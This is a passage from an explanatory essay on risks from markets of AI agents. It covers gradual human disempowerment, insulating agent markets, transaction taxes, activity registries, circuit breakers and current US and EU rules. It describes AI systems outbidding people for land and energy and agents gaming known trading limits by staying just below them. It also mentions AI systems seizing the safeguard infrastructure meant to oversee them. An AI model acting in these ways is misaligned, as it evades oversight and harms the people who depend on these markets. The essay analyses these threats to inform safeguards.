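The last link depends mainly on who lends to agents and how much. Independent trade on x402 is too small to threaten a bank even if all of it failed. That would change if banks accepted agents' tokens as collateral, or if companies depended on agents for supplies they couldn't quickly buy elsewhere.

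### Gradual disempowerment

Harm could also spread slowly, without a crash. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work and consent. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers educated and healthy, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours.

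Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Most of the economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people. If AI does the work, workers lose their income, and what people want has less influence on what companies produce. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose to faster competitors, as in Critch's production web.

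Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so can neglect taxpayers. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but have little say. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Attempts to help can shift the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on the state more than it depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to protect their position.

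Some historical evidence supports the claim that institutions treat people better when they need them, but it is mixed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

No direct evidence exists for the later steps. Nobody has seen AI replace most human labour, a government abandon its citizens because it no longer needed their work, or a society permanently lose control in this way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, such as cases where users' choices no longer reflect their own values. It suggests that teams of people and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. But it treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and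 structural than anything it measures in individual conversations.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that if AI systems do what their owners want, the profits still belong to people. A few owners might become extremely powerful, which would be bad for everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Well-aligned systems could also warn people that they were giving away too much.

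Defenders reply that owning something is worth little without a state that protects property, and that people who live entirely on dividends would have no wages to rebuild from if they lost their savings. They also expect a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than any official or voter, and they say people may ignore a warning if acting on it would cost them money now. These replies show how people could lose control even if each AI system were well aligned, but they don't show that this is likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts part of the cultural argument. Until now, ideas that made people unable to work tended to die out with the groups that held them, and this limit would disappear if society no longer needed human labour.

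Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that worsens harm but omit the feedback that would slow it. People organise, strike, vote and sometimes revolt when they feel threatened. They may also react to what they expect AI to do before it happens, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that AI-run surveillance and policing could defeat protests before they became effective. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, when governments still need human police officers and taxpayers. The prospect of resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, though a violent conflict over AI could also do a great deal of harm.

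In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett questions whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad at all. He points out that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. The example is good evidence that losing relative power isn't always a disaster. But former aristocrats could still earn a living and vote in societies that needed their citizens, and the argument about AI is that nobody would have that protection.

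*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back, so dependence on AI isn't enough by itself. A town that relies heavily on agents to run its power grid has not been permanently disempowered if its engineers can still take over.

### Insulating an agent market

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection for designed markets because they don't expect any single layer to be enough. On a permissionless network, which anyone can join without approval, safeguards depend instead on whoever controls something the agents need.

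Insulation means that agents can reach the outside world only through approved channels, with a person checking payments or code before they affect real systems. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "leakage problem", since every useful channel can also let harm out. Human checking would also require many staff. At 30 seconds per payment, one person could check 960 in an eight-hour day. Ling and colleagues counted an average of about 488,000 x402 payments a day, which would take more than 500 people to check.

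Financial history suggests that separating markets contains harm when it limits the debts between them. Banks came through the Terra collapse mostly unharmed because they had lent little to the crypto companies that failed. Harm can also spread from banks to crypto. In March 2023, USDC fell to about 87 cents after its issuer, Circle, revealed that $3.3 billion of its reserves was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. An agent market that used USDC would have been in trouble even if its agents had done nothing wrong.

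Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at particular addresses, and exchanges can refuse to convert an agent currency into dollars. Both can therefore partly insulate the wider economy by restricting how money leaves the agent market, but neither can stop agents from trading other tokens with one another on a blockchain.

### Taxing external harm

Tomašev and colleagues would also make agents pay for harm to others. In their example, an agent that adds information to a shared database pays a high fee if it is 95 per cent identical to existing entries, because such duplicates make the database slower and less accurate for everyone. They also suggest tiny taxes on interactions between agents. A tax of a tenth of a cent per message would add $1 to the cost of a thousand-message negotiation, but only half a cent to one that took five messages.

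Sweden tried a related idea by taxing share trades in the 1980s. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market*, found that prices did not become steadier and that more than half of the trading had moved to London by 1990. Agents could move to another blockchain much more easily than those traders could move to London.

Britain's tax on share purchases has lasted longer partly because it applies to British companies' shares wherever people trade them. A stablecoin issuer could similarly build a fee into the token's contract. The contract for Tether's stablecoin on Ethereum already includes an option to charge one, which Tether has set to zero. But such a fee would fall equally on useful and harmful payments. Charging only for harm requires someone to measure it, and a smart contract can't detect whether a trade caused someone outside it to lose money.

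### Activity records and legal owners

Activity records would cover agents' decisions as well as their payments. Each entry would be cryptographically linked to the one before, so that nobody could secretly change it. Investigators could then trace a loss back through a chain of agents.

Good records help people understand a crash but don't necessarily prevent one. After the flash crash, US regulators took almost five months to publish their main findings. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a shared record of orders and trades, which took them about a decade. Public blockchains already provide much of this kind of record for payments, and Garcia Seuma could measure the October cascade only because Hyperliquid publishes every forced sale. But Terra's public ledger also helped investors withdraw faster during the run.

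Validators can ensure that payments are recorded, but not an agent's instructions or reasoning. A marketplace or insurer could require a record of these as a condition of doing business.

Tomašev and colleagues, like Ruan and Zhang, want to register every agent under a verified legal owner. Regulators adopted a similar idea after the 2008 financial crisis, when they struggled to work out which companies owed each other money. Since 2018, EU rules have stopped investment firms from trading for a client company that lacks a standard identification code. Firms follow the rule because they need a licence. A similar rule for agents would be harder to enforce, since anyone can create a wallet without a licence.

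*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving an agent a legal identity through an "A-corp", a company that people own and an AI system runs. Victims could then make claims against the company's assets. Critics fear that A-corps would hasten the gradual disempowerment of humans, and the paper's reply is that someone will receive the profits from automation with or without them. That is true, but victims may get nothing unless A-corps are required to keep enough money. Without such a requirement, an owner could leave $10 in a company whose agent can do $10,000 of damage.

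Registries also give power to whoever runs them. A dishonest operator could shut out competitors or leave its own agents unregistered. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people or AI systems could take control of such infrastructure and use its safeguards against others.

### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker slows or stops trading when activity passes a danger level. Tomašev and colleagues would start with small measures, such as higher fees or limits on how often an agent can act, and reserve a complete pause for emergencies.

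During the flash crash, an automatic five-second halt in S&P 500 futures gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. But trading halts worked less well in China in January 2016, when new rules paused share trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 per cent. Trading hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. Many observers think investors rushed to sell before the market closed, so the limits may have sped up the fall.

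Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to exploit a known limit by keeping their activity just below it, so they recommend triggers that change and stay secret. Secrecy is difficult on a public blockchain, where anyone can read a smart contract's rules. Participants would also need to trust the operator of a secret trigger to use it fairly.

An exchange can pause its own market, and a blockchain's validators can stop the whole network if enough of them agree. Terra's validators did so on 12 May 2022, after most of the money had gone. Other networks keep running when one stops, so an agent might be unable to sell tokens on the paused network to repay a debt on another. A badly coordinated pause could therefore cause the defaults it was supposed to prevent.

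*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) adds that when users hold their own assets, there is often too little time for people to decide how to recover losses, so the system has to restore solvency by a rule that runs immediately. A pause in trading therefore needs rules for what happens to debts during the pause.

### Rules in force and on the books

By late 2026, the US and the EU had adopted rules that cover parts of this problem, but those rules mainly target stablecoins, financial companies and individual AI systems, not markets of agents.

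| Rule | What it requires | Main gap for agent markets |
|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules, since 2018 | Firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems and be able to stop them | Covers financial instruments such as shares, not most agent purchases |
| EU crypto-asset rules, fully in force since December 2024 | Stablecoin issuers must hold reserves and redeem coins at face value | Excludes services that are fully decentralised |
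| EU rules on crypto transfers, since December 2024 | Crypto companies must record who sends and receives each transfer | Excludes direct transfers between private wallets |
| US GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025 | Stablecoin issuers must hold safe reserves and be able to freeze coins when the law requires it | Regulates issuers, not the agents that spend the coins |

The reserve rules address Terra's main weakness, because redemptions would draw on cash and safe assets instead of a second token. The rules wouldn't have prevented the October liquidations, which came from traders' debts. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary buying and selling.

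Two US court rulings show that regulators have more influence over a permissionless network where agents rely on an identifiable company or group than where they use only code that nobody controls. In 2023 a federal court held that Ooki DAO, an organisation run by token holders, was legally responsible for offering illegal trading, and fined it about $644,000. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the US Treasury could not impose sanctions on certain smart contracts belonging to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, because nobody owned or could change them.
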